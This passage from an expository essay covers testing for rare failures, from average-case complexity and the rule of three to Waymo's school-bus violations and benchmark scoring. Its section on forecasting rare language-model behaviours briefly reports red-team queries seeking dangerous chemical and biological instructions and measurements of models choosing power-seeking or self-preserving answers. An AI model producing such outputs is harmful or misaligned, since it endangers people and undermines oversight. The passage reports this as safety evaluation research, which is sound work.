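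Nobody can use this as a test distribution, because no program can compute K for every string, and a tester who ran random programs instead could not tell which would finish. The guarantee can also be weak, because the constant c grows exponentially with the length of the program that finds the slow inputs, and that program contains the algorithm itself. If a solver's code does not compress below 10,000 bits, the proof guarantees its slowest input a probability of only about 2^−10,000. The true probability may be much larger when the slow inputs have a simpler description, as they do for quicksort. Li and Vitanyi note that the average comes closer to the worst case when the slow inputs are easier to describe.

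They also argue that worst cases matter in practice, because real inputs come from computable processes and should therefore resemble draws from the universal distribution more than uniform ones. Their mathematics supports only the weaker claim that a typical output of any computable process has a universal weight within a constant factor of its actual probability, where the constant depends on the process. But tossing a fair coin is also a computable process, and it almost never produces a sorted list. Programmers know from experience that sorted lists are common, which can't be derived from a theorem about computability.

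Efficient distributions can only partly replace the universal distribution. Miltersen (1990), in *The Complexity of Malign Ensembles*, proved that no distribution whose probabilities are computable in polynomial time can make average and worst cases equal for all algorithms that take more than linear time. Antunes and Fortnow (2005), in *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, limited the running time of the programs that count as descriptions. Under an unproved hardness assumption, the resulting distribution is universal among those that a program can sample in polynomial time.

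### Adding noise to the bad inputs

Noise has the opposite effect on simple inputs, as the *simplex method* shows. This method solves *linear programs*, which are problems of maximizing a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. The inequalities enclose a many-sided solid, and the method moves from each corner to a better neighbouring one until there is none. When several neighbouring corners are better, a *pivot rule* determines which comes next.

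The simplex method is fast in practice, but Klee and Minty found in 1972 that it can be extremely slow. In the two-variable case of their construction, the goal is to maximize y subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and x/4 ≤ y ≤ 1 − x/4. The corners, in order of increasing y, are (0, 0), (1, 1/4), (1, 3/4) and (0, 1). An edge connects the first corner to the last, but if the method moves to (1, 1/4) first, it passes through all four. The version with d variables has 2^d corners and a path through all of them along which the objective always increases. Under some common pivot rules, the number of steps grows exponentially with d.

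Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, asked what happens when small random errors disturb such an input. They defined the *smoothed* running time as

the maximum over inputs x of the average of T(x + σ‖x‖g)

where T is the running time, ‖x‖ measures the size of the numbers in x, g is a list of independent Gaussian random numbers and σ sets the amount of noise. With σ = 0 this is the worst case. When σ is so large that the noise drowns out x, it becomes an average over random inputs. Spielman and Teng proved that for one version of the simplex method, the smoothed running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/σ.

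*Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) gives the original bound as σ^−30 d^55 n^86 steps for d variables and n inequalities, up to a constant factor. The paper's own bound, for a different version of the method, is σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4) steps. With 100 variables, 1,000 inequalities, σ = 0.01 and constants of 1, the first formula gives 10^428 steps and the second about 93 million.

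In the SciLogs interview *What is smoothed analysis?*, Spielman repeats Teng's comparison that nobody wearing boxing gloves could build an example that takes the method a long time. The slow inputs need precise coefficients, and random low-order digits destroy that precision. Those digits also make simple inputs complex, so noise reduces the probability of exactly the inputs that the universal distribution makes more likely. The two theorems do not conflict, because they average over different distributions.

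A tester who adds independent noise to every input will therefore seldom see the simplex method at its worst. This doesn't matter if users' inputs are noisy in the same way, but *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) gives good reasons to doubt that they are. In most practical linear programs, fewer than 0.1 percent of the coefficients are non-zero, whereas Gaussian noise makes all of them non-zero. If the noise leaves the zeros alone, the simplex method still takes exponentially many steps on Klee and Minty's example under one well-known pivot rule. Real coefficients can also depend on each other in ways that independent noise destroys. In the practical problem PILOT4, random changes of 0.1 percent to the coefficients of one constraint make the original solution violate that constraint by 150 percent on average.

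Adding noise to a problem's numbers also cannot help when the difficulty lies elsewhere, as in a SAT formula, which contains no numbers. *Smoothed Analysis of the Art Gallery Problem* (2018) cites a general result about optimisation problems made of yes-or-no choices, such as which items to pack in a bag. Such smoothing makes one of these problems solvable in polynomial time only if the problem already has an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the numbers, rather than in how many digits they have.

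One can also reverse the order and let an adversary change a random input. *The converse of smoothed analysis*, by Aaronson, describes a question of this type from Timothy Gowers and an answer that Allan Sly sketched in 2010. The adversary receives n^(1+ε) random three-literal clauses on n variables, for a small ε, and chooses which to keep. Some of the clauses can force all the variables in a large group to be equal, so the group acts as one variable. Other clauses can then link the groups into any 3-SAT formula on n^ε variables. A large enough random pool therefore contains structured hard formulas, but isolating them requires a deliberate choice of clauses.

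### Running an algorithm on its own failures

Suppose SAT is *worst-case hard*, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm decides every formula correctly. *If NP Languages are Hard on the Worst-Case* (Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma, 2007) proves that for every polynomial-time SAT algorithm, there is then a distribution on which it often errs, and that another polynomial-time program can sample from that distribution. For a deterministic algorithm, the error rate is at least 1/6 at infinitely many input lengths. For a randomized algorithm, the paper proves a rate of 3/100 under a closely related assumption.

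The proof is constructive. Let A be the algorithm, which answers yes or no when asked whether a formula is satisfiable. The proof limits A to n^a steps on inputs of length n, for some fixed a, so the theorem also covers accurate but slow solvers, provided a timeout counts as a "no".

The first step is to build a search procedure S from A. S runs A on the formula and gives up if the answer is no. If the answer is yes, S sets the first variable to true and then to false, and runs A on both simplified formulas. It keeps a formula for which A answers yes and moves on to the next variable. Once every variable has a value, S checks directly whether the assignment satisfies the original formula. S therefore answers yes only when it has found a satisfying assignment.

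Sometimes S gets stuck, because A answers yes to a formula and no to both simplified versions. A formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one of the two versions is, so at least one of the three answers must be wrong. For example, A might answer yes to

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)

and then no for x true and no for x false. Here both of the last two answers are wrong, since y false and z true completes the first case, and y true and z false completes the second. On a large formula nobody may know which of the three answers is wrong, but the argument doesn't need to know. S can also get stuck at the very end, with an assignment that makes the formula false. In that case A has answered yes to a formula with no variables left that is plainly false.

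The second step writes down this claim:

there is a satisfiable formula x of length n for which S finds no satisfying assignment

If the claim is true, it has a proof that is quick to check: the formula x, an assignment that satisfies it, and a record of S failing on it. The standard Cook–Levin construction turns any such claim into a SAT formula φ that is satisfiable exactly when the claim is true. Building φ requires A's code and time limit, because φ must encode what A does.

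The third step runs S on φ. Assume that n is a length at which the claim is true, so φ is satisfiable. There are three possible outcomes:

1. S gives up at once. Then A answered no to φ, which is an error.
2. S gets stuck. Then it has found at most three formulas, and A is wrong about at least one of them.
3. S finds a satisfying assignment for φ. That assignment spells out a satisfiable formula x on which S fails. Running S on x must lead to outcome 1 or 2, with x in place of φ.

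Every case yields at most three formulas, and A is wrong about at least one of them. If SAT is worst-case hard, the claim is true for infinitely many n. Otherwise, S would solve SAT in polynomial time with only finitely many exceptions, which one could list.

The figure of 1/6 comes from picking one of at most six formulas at random. The formulas produced for a given n may be as short as x or as long as φ, so a sampler that must output a fixed length gets its candidates by running the procedure for two values of n.

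For randomised algorithms, Vereshchagin (2011), in *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma’s paper*, calculates that the original construction achieves an error rate of nearly 1/6 if the output length may vary, and then raises this to nearly 1/3. The original sampler chooses each of the three formulas with probability 1/3. Vereshchagin's sampler first runs A many times on each formula. If A gives its usual answer to a formula less than two-thirds of the time, the sampler outputs that formula, because A then gives each answer at least about a third of the time and one of them must be wrong. Otherwise, it chooses each formula with probability proportional to 1/(2u − 1), where u is the share of runs that gave the usual answer. If the shares are 1, 0.9 and 0.7, the error rate is about 39 percent whichever of the three usual answers is wrong. Vereshchagin left open whether the rate can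 be raised from 1/3 to 1/2, the error rate of random guessing.

### How far the theorem reaches

The assumption that SAT is worst-case hard is the same as P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect this assumption, since the new algorithms still take more than polynomial time. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP long regarded as a warm-up for it. P ≠ NP remains unproved. The theorem needs the assumption only to guarantee that every efficient algorithm fails somewhere. The three steps work at any length where S misses a satisfiable formula, whether or not P equals NP.

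The amount of computation is a more serious limit. The procedure takes about n^(d·a²) steps for some constant d. For an algorithm with a cubic time limit (a = 3) and d = 1, that is 10^18 steps at n = 100, or 32 years at a billion steps a second. To describe failures on 100-bit inputs, the formula φ has to allow for a million steps in every call to A. It may therefore be too long for any program with a maximum input length, including a language model with a fixed context window.

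The tester also gets no proof of failure. If S makes no mistakes at the chosen length, the procedure can still output formulas, with no indication that S handles them correctly. In 2007 Gutfreund and colleagues posed the problem of building a "dream-breaker", which would output a satisfiable formula that the algorithm gets wrong, along with an assignment that satisfies it. Vereshchagin cites later work that achieves this at infinitely many lengths, under the same kind of hardness assumption.

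Each algorithm gets its own distribution, and the sampler needs more time than the algorithm because it has to run the algorithm to find its errors. Gutfreund and colleagues also describe one distribution that works against every polynomial-time algorithm. It picks a random program from the start of a list of all programs, runs it for slightly more than polynomial time, and returns its output. This works because every algorithm's sampler is on the list. But a sampler with 10,000 bits of code comes at around position 2^10,000, so the guaranteed error rate is below 2^−10,000, much as with the universal distribution.

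Nobody knows whether P ≠ NP implies that some single distribution, samplable in polynomial time, is hard for every efficient algorithm. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls a version of this question a central problem. The natural way to prove the implication would be to find a procedure that solves every formula by querying any program that does well on average. *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2005) shows that if the procedure must fix all its queries in advance, it cannot exist unless the *polynomial hierarchy*, a ladder of problem classes built on top of NP, collapses to its third level, which theorists consider unlikely. In 2021 Hirahara proved a partial result for the whole hierarchy. If some problem in it needs more than 2^(O(n/log n)) time in the worst case, then some problem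 in it is hard on average under a fixed samplable distribution.

Cryptography depends on a stronger assumption, that *one-way functions* exist. These are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. If they exist, a tester can choose a random input, compute the output, and write "some input gives this output" as a formula. Every efficient algorithm will often fail to find a satisfying assignment, though the tester already has one. But such a test would show only that an algorithm cannot invert this function. It would not reveal failures on the pigeonhole formulas.

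Gutfreund and colleagues conclude from their theorem that if SAT is worst-case hard, a fast method for it can be reliable only on particular distributions, provided that "samplable in polynomial time" is a good model of real-life inputs. That model is broad enough to include programs that take a solver's code, simulate it and search for its mistakes, which is not how hardware designers produce their formulas. The theorem does not guarantee that the formulas it yields resemble anything a user would submit, or that Q(F), the share of real use that falls in the failure region, is above zero. It best fits the case of an attacker who has the solver's code and a reason to make it fail.

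## What a test sample with no failures can establish

A tester who doesn't have a system's code, or lacks the resources to search it for errors, usually has only a sample of inputs and a count of failures. If the count is zero, a short calculation shows how large a failure region the sample could have missed.

### The chance of missing a region

Suppose a system always fails on inputs in F, and a tester draws n inputs independently from P. Let p be the failure mass P(F). One draw misses F with probability 1 − p, so all n draws miss it with probability

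(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If the failure rate p is one in a million and the number of test inputs n is 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 0.1 percent. If people use the system 100 million times on inputs with the same distribution, they should expect about 100 failures.

To find out what a clean sample rules out, set the probability of a clean sample to 5 percent and solve for p:

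(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The *rule of three* states that if a sample of n tests has no failures, 3/n is an upper limit on the true failure rate with 95 percent confidence. If the rate were higher, fewer than one sample of that size in 20 would have no failures. A thousand tests with no failures give a limit of 0.3 percent, which would still allow 300,000 failures in 100 million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million tests with no failures.

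The probability that the failure rate is below 3/n also depends on what the tester knew beforehand, so it can differ from 95 percent. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a product has a fault affecting one input in 250, and a 10 percent chance that it has no fault. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the engineer should still think there is a 14 percent chance that the product has the fault, even though the fault's rate of 0.4 percent is above the 0.3 percent limit.

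The limit covers the total failure rate, however many separate regions contribute to it. It can be very weak for one uncommon kind of input. If only 5 of the 1,000 test inputs involve school buses, a system that fails on 45 percent of such inputs would still pass all five about 5 percent of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the draws are independent and that the tester notices every failure. If a benchmark's 1,000 questions come from 50 templates, and a model gets either all or none of the questions from a template right, the benchmark amounts to 50 tests and the limit is about 6 percent. If the tester's checks catch only half the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

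### When use differs from the test

The rule of three limits P(F), but the number of failures in use depends on Q(F). The two are linked by a ratio:

Q(F) = P(F) × [Q(F)/P(F)] ≤ (3/n) × [Q(F)/P(F)]

The ratio is how many times more often inputs from F occur in use than in testing. With three million clean tests and a ratio of 1, the limit is 100 failures in 100 million uses. With a ratio of 90, roughly the gap between IBM's and Intel's assumptions about Pentium operands, the limit is 9,000. If P(F) is zero, no number of tests gives any limit. For example, a generator of random 3-SAT formulas can never produce the pigeonhole formula for ten holes, because that formula has clauses of ten literals.

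A tester who has seen no failures doesn't know what F is, and so cannot measure this ratio directly. But if no input is more than R times as common in use as in testing, then Q(F) is at most R × P(F) for every possible F. Testing on a random sample of recent real inputs keeps R close to 1 as long as use does not change.

Testers can also make the ratio small on purpose. Suppose one kind of input makes up one use in 10,000, and testers use half of the 1,000 tests on it. For failures within that kind, the ratio is 1/5,000, so a clean result limits them to about 0.6 per million uses. All other inputs get half as many tests, so the limit on their failures doubles. Testers can do this only for kinds of input that someone thought to list.

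### Forecasting from elicitation probabilities

Testers can measure more than whether a language model passes or fails, because most language models generate text partly at random. A query that produced a harmless answer once might produce a harmful one on the thousandth try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the probability that a query produces a specified bad output the query's *elicitation probability*. It uses the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest values in a much larger deployment.

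Let t(N) be the elicitation probability that only one query in N exceeds. In a deployment of N queries, the worst query should have an elicitation probability of roughly t(N). A test of 1,000 queries gives direct estimates of t(100) and t(1,000), but not of t(100,000). To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, predicts that under fairly general conditions the top end of such a distribution approaches one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume the *Gumbel* form. In that case, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In terms of the original probabilities, the line is a power law:

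−log t(N) = C × N^(−k)

where the fit determines C and k.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. A test that sampled one answer per query would almost certainly show no failures. If t is the probability that one query in N exceeds, −log₁₀ t falls from 6 to 4 as N rises from 100 to 1,000. If each further tenfold increase in N also multiplies it by two-thirds, the next two values are 2.67 and 1.78. We would then expect one query in 10,000 to have an elicitation probability above 0.2 percent, and one in 100,000 above 1.7 percent.

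Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, then split the queries into small test sets and larger simulated deployments. In most experiments, the bad output was one fixed text, because its probability can be calculated without sampling any answers. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal curve to all the test queries instead of only the top ten. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

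| Forecast | Error with the top-ten fit | Error with the log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the deployment | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability, from 1,000 test queries | 6-fold | 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one bad output, from 1,000 test queries | 20-fold | 300-fold |

The forecasts in the top row were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were typically wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more. The top-ten fit underestimated the true value 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal fit. This difference matters because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

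The chance of at least one bad output can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce one. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a bad output, the chance of getting at least one is 63 percent.

In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would have an elicitation probability above one half in 75 percent of cases. Jones and colleagues also varied a model's standing instructions and measured how often it chose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. When no test instruction had pushed the probability of such an answer above one half, the forecasts were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the log-normal fit.

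All of this depends on the test and deployment queries coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues designed their experiments to meet this condition and did not study what happens when it fails, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Their simulated deployments were also at most 1,000 times as large as the tests, so forecasts for billions of queries are extrapolations.

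Structured failures are a further problem even when the distributions match. Suppose one query in 50,000 has an unusual format to which the model nearly always gives a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2 percent chance of including one, so the ten highest scores will almost certainly come from ordinary queries, and the line through them may not predict how the model responds to the unusual format. The method works best when elicitation probabilities rise gradually from ordinary queries to the worst ones. On a deterministic system such as the Pentium, every elicitation probability is 0 or 1, so a test with no failures yields only zeros, which can't be extrapolated.

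### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Another line of research tries to measure a rare event's probability directly, with far fewer runs than plain sampling would need. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares several such methods on a task devised by Wu and Hilton. The task is to estimate how often a small language model, given random input, ranks one particular *token* (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. The true probabilities lie between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

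*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution, P′, chosen to trigger the event more often, and corrects for the change:

estimate = average of [1 if the event occurs, otherwise 0] × P(x)/P′(x)

If P′ makes a triggering input 10,000 times more common, each hit counts as 1/10,000 of a hit. This correction is a mismatch ratio for a single input, and here the tester knows it because they chose both distributions. But for the rarest tokens, the search often finds no triggering input, so the estimate is zero.

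Two other methods work with *activations*, the model's internal numbers just before it picks a token, instead of searching through text. Wu and Hilton's method splits each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, so 1,000 activations yield a million combinations. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which they are not, and its estimates tend to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

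Parulekar and Liu adapted *multilevel splitting*, which breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. A probability of one in a billion, for instance, is nine successive steps of one in ten. The method gives each activation a score for how close the target token is to ranking first. At each level, it does the following:

1. It sets a threshold using the current scores and records the share of activations above it.
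2. It discards the activations below the threshold and copies the survivors.
3. It moves the copies by small random steps, rejecting any step that would take one back below the threshold.

The method repeats this until the target token ranks first, then multiplies the recorded shares together. The random steps follow a statistical model fitted to real activations, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how accurate that model is. Some of the activations the method reaches may not correspond to any possible text.

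Comparing such methods requires scoring their errors, which is difficult when an estimate is zero. Suppose the true probability is one in a million. Under ordinary squared error, an estimate of zero scores 81 times better than an estimate of one in 100,000, although the zero would lead people to believe the event is impossible. Scoring by ratios or logarithms penalizes a tenfold error equally at every scale, but gives an estimate of zero an infinite penalty. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates before scoring them, but the adjustment requires the true probabilities that the methods are supposed to estimate.

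Parulekar and Liu instead score an estimate p by

the integral from q to p of (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily low estimates are penalized relative to high ones. At α = 1.5, the two are penalized about equally. At α = 2, an estimate ten times too low gets nearly five times the penalty of one ten times too high.

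The choice of α changed the ranking. With roughly equal penalties, the splitting method did better on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, Wu and Hilton's method did best because it tends to overestimate. The best estimator therefore depends on which error is worse. Reporting a failure rate of 0/n after a sample with no failures underestimates any true rate above zero, while reporting 3/n deliberately favors overestimating it.

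These methods are still far from practical testing. The models had one to four layers, the inputs were strings of independent random tokens, and the event was a single token. Parulekar and Liu also mention two other 2026 papers that deal with full answers. One of them, by Angell and colleagues, uses importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probability of a fixed query. Any such estimate is for the input distribution the researcher specified, so applying it to real use still requires the mismatch ratio.

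### Whether rare failures matter

One could object that if a failure region is rare enough in use, nobody needs to find it. The expected harm is

number of uses × Q(F) × harm per failure

and when this is small, testers have better things to do. Jones and colleagues raise a related concern about deliberate searches for bad behaviour, which can turn up cases too rare ever to occur in use. The objection is sound for a failure that happens once in a million uses and costs someone a few seconds. It is much weaker if the number of uses is very large, if Q(F) can change, or if the harm from separate failures does not simply add up.

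Jones and colleagues note that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. At one failure per million, each billion queries produce 1,000 failures.

Q(F) can also rise without any change to the system. If a driverless car mishandles school buses, Q(F) will be higher in September, when they are on the road every weekday, than it was during testing in July, when the car met hardly any.

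An attacker who searches for failures and finds an input in F can reuse it to make the system fail as often as they like. Randomness in the system's outputs gives little protection, because an input that causes a failure once in 100 tries on average has a 95 percent chance of causing at least one in 300 tries.

The failures may also affect the same group of people. If a system fails once in a million uses, but only for a group that accounts for one use in 10,000, the failure rate for that group is 1 percent. Identical copies of a system share their faults, which causes a similar problem. The Texas Tribune (2026) quotes an Austin official who said that human drivers ticketed for passing a stopped school bus tend not to do it again, whereas cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, kept doing it.

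### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's cars have a good average safety record by the company's own analysis. Waymo (2026) compared more than 220 million driverless miles, through March 2026, with human driving in the same areas. It found that its cars had 94 percent fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries. During part of that period, the cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing.

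The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and concludes that there had probably been other cases. The Austin school district then counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, in a letter published by NHTSA.

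NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars had a feature meant to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. It did not cause this problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus might calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known event was on 22 September. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

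These incidents resemble a failure region in that they share a description and a cause. The cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, but that mileage could not be used to set an upper limit on the rate of this failure, because the rule of three applies only to repeated tests of the same system and the software changed afterwards. Crash statistics would not have shown the failure either, because driving past a bus does not count as a crash.

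The absence of collisions is also weak evidence that the behaviour was safe. If the 12 citations and the event of 22 September were the only cases, 13 events without a collision are compatible with a collision risk of up to 21 percent per event. The actual risk was probably much lower because the cars' systems for detecting people still worked, but that conclusion rests on knowledge of the cars' engineering rather than on the sample.

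The published record does not include the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus and waited correctly, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate per encounter or compare it with that of human drivers. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed that the November update had made its cars better than people in this situation.

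The locations of the violations are also hard to interpret. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) lists 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. The two cities account for about 11 percent of Waymo's driverless miles through June 2026, according to the company's published figures. The other cities may have had fewer violations, or fewer buses with cameras to record them.

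Violations continued after the update. Five of Austin's 19 violations came after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place, though the rollout continued until 17 November. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test with two cars, and a district official told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed.

At least one later case was not purely a software failure. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January in which a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car then prompted a remote human assistant to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals, and drove on after the assistant wrongly answered no. Five other vehicles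 also passed the bus.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had been adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete, but Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). If violations had continued at Austin's 2025 rate of 1.5 a week, two school weeks without one would have been unlikely. About 20 school weeks without a violation would put the upper limit on the rate at about one every seven weeks, provided that schools and police still recorded and cited violations as reliably as before.

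## How benchmark design and scoring conceal failures

The rule of three applies when testers draw inputs at random from a known distribution. Benchmark builders seldom do this. They collect questions they can find and grade, write each one in a single form, usually record one answer to it, and report the average. Each of these habits can hide a failure region, even if graders make no mistakes.

### Choosing the questions

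If no question in a benchmark falls in F, then P(F) is zero and failures there cannot affect the score. Convenience is one cause of such gaps. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google describe a new benchmark in *Humanity's First Exam*. To decide which skills to test, they started from social media posts about elementary mistakes by language models. They left out image generation because they wanted answers they could grade objectively, and they limited the test to single exchanges. A model that fails only in long conversations, or only when it uses other software, would lose no marks on this benchmark.

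Benchmarks also conceal failures because their builders favour difficult questions. A test that every model passes cannot be used to rank them, so builders look for questions that current models get wrong, often in specialised fields. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, consists of 2,500 questions that require expert knowledge. A model could do well on these and still fail at tasks that seemed too easy to include.

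Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, is meant to fill that gap. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

But this benchmark also favours questions that models get wrong. Each *seed* question had to test a single skill and produce at least one error when five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each answered it four times in May and June 2026. It also had to be easy to explain and easy for people to solve, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. In all, 321 seeds met these conditions. The final benchmark has 544 prompts, in 136 families of four, covering 20 skills. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a family as one seed and three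 variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic.

If each of the five models gets a question wrong 10 percent of the time, the chance of at least one error in 20 answers is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent. If they each get it wrong 1 percent of the time, the chance is 18 percent. The harder question is nearly five times as likely to pass this filter, so the benchmark's error rates don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions. The rates are probably too high for the five models used in the filtering, and the size of the bias for newer models is unknown.

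### A failing group inside a good average

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 20 of which require reading a clock face. One model gets all 20 of these wrong and the other 980 right. A second model also makes 20 errors, but they are scattered over all kinds of questions. Both score 98 percent, with a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. Someone who wants a model to read clocks would find the first useless and the second right about 98 percent of the time.

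Scoring each group separately reveals the difference, and 20 questions are enough. A model that could read more than 14 percent of clock faces would have less than a 5 percent chance of getting all 20 wrong. Averaging hides this evidence even though it is already in the data. It can even hide that a program never examines the questions. A program that always answers "satisfiable" scores 90 percent on a test where 90 percent of the formulas are satisfiable.

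However, testers can only check a group they have thought of, and searching through many groups produces false alarms. If the 1,000 questions fall into 50 groups of 20, the second model will make two or more errors in about three of the groups by chance, scoring 90 percent or lower there even though it has no particular weakness. A tester who notices such a group after seeing the results needs new questions of the same kind to check whether the weakness is real.

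Medical imaging provides a well-known real case of this problem, which Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) called *hidden stratification* in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. One model they examined was designed to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. They measured its performance by *AUC*, the probability that the model gives a random image with the condition a higher score than a random image without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

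The model's overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat pneumothorax, so patients with one had already been diagnosed. The model did worse on untreated patients, who had the most to gain from a correct warning. The dataset's labels recorded only whether an image showed pneumothorax, so a routine evaluation would not have separated the two groups.

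The overall AUC also depends on the mix of patients. If the images without pneumothorax stay the same, it is a weighted average of the AUCs for pneumothorax patients with and without drains. The same model would score about 0.92 on a test set in which 90 percent of the pneumothorax patients had drains, and about 0.79 on one in which 10 percent did. An AUC of 0.77 is still far better than guessing, so this failure was much milder than the one on clock faces, but it affected the patients for whom the model mattered most.

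### Credit for one success or for all

If a model gets only one try per question, a tester cannot tell whether it always fails on the same few questions or occasionally fails on any of them. Asking the failed questions again would usually show which.

Researchers who collect several answers per question can score them in two ways. *pass@k* is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one of k tries, and *pass^k* is the share that it answers correctly in all k. If a model has a probability s of answering a question correctly, and the tries are independent, the question contributes on average

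1 − (1 − s)^k to pass@k, and s^k to pass^k

For s = 0.5 and k = 4, these are 94 percent and 6 percent.

pass@k is a sensible measure when something can reliably pick out the correct answer, such as a program that checks proofs. Otherwise, it can hide a serious weakness. Take a failure region where the model is right only one time in ten. Its pass@10 there is 65 percent, and its pass@50 is over 99 percent. A region where the model never succeeds would still show up, but many failure regions in language models are not so absolute.

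Humanity's First Exam shows how much the choice of score matters. Its main score, *family pass^4*, credits a model with a family only if it is right every time. A more lenient score, *family pass@4*, requires only one success. For 12 representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, Kelly and colleagues report lenient scores between 98.5 and 100 percent and strict scores between 18.6 and 92.4 percent. The lenient score therefore barely separates the best model from one that consistently solves fewer than one family in five.

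### Random errors or a failure region?

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly on a single try but averaged only 85.8 percent on the strict family score, with a range of 80.5 to 92.4 percent. Some of this drop is inevitable because a family requires many correct answers in a row.

Faisal gives the number as 16, with four tries at each of the four prompts. The published scores fit this definition. If one correct answer per prompt were enough, a model with 96 percent accuracy would pass at least 82 percent of families, allowing for rounding, even if every error fell in a different family. But one of the top five models passed only 80.5 percent.

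The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8 percent of single tries. If each answer had an independent 2.2 percent chance of being wrong, Astra would pass

0.978^16 ≈ 70 percent

of the families. It passed 92.4 percent. With only 136 families, that figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, far too little to explain the difference. So Astra's errors must have been concentrated in a few families.

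The table compares Astra with three imaginary models that have the same single-try accuracy. All four average 0.35 errors per family. Dividing 0.35 by the share of families a model fails gives its average number of errors in a failed family.

| Pattern of errors | Families passed | Errors per failed family, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer has a 2.2 percent chance of being wrong | 70% | 1.2 |
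| The model always fails on 2.2 percent of prompts, scattered at random | 91.5% | 4.1 |
| The model always fails on 2.2 percent of families | 97.8% | 16 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% | 4.6 |

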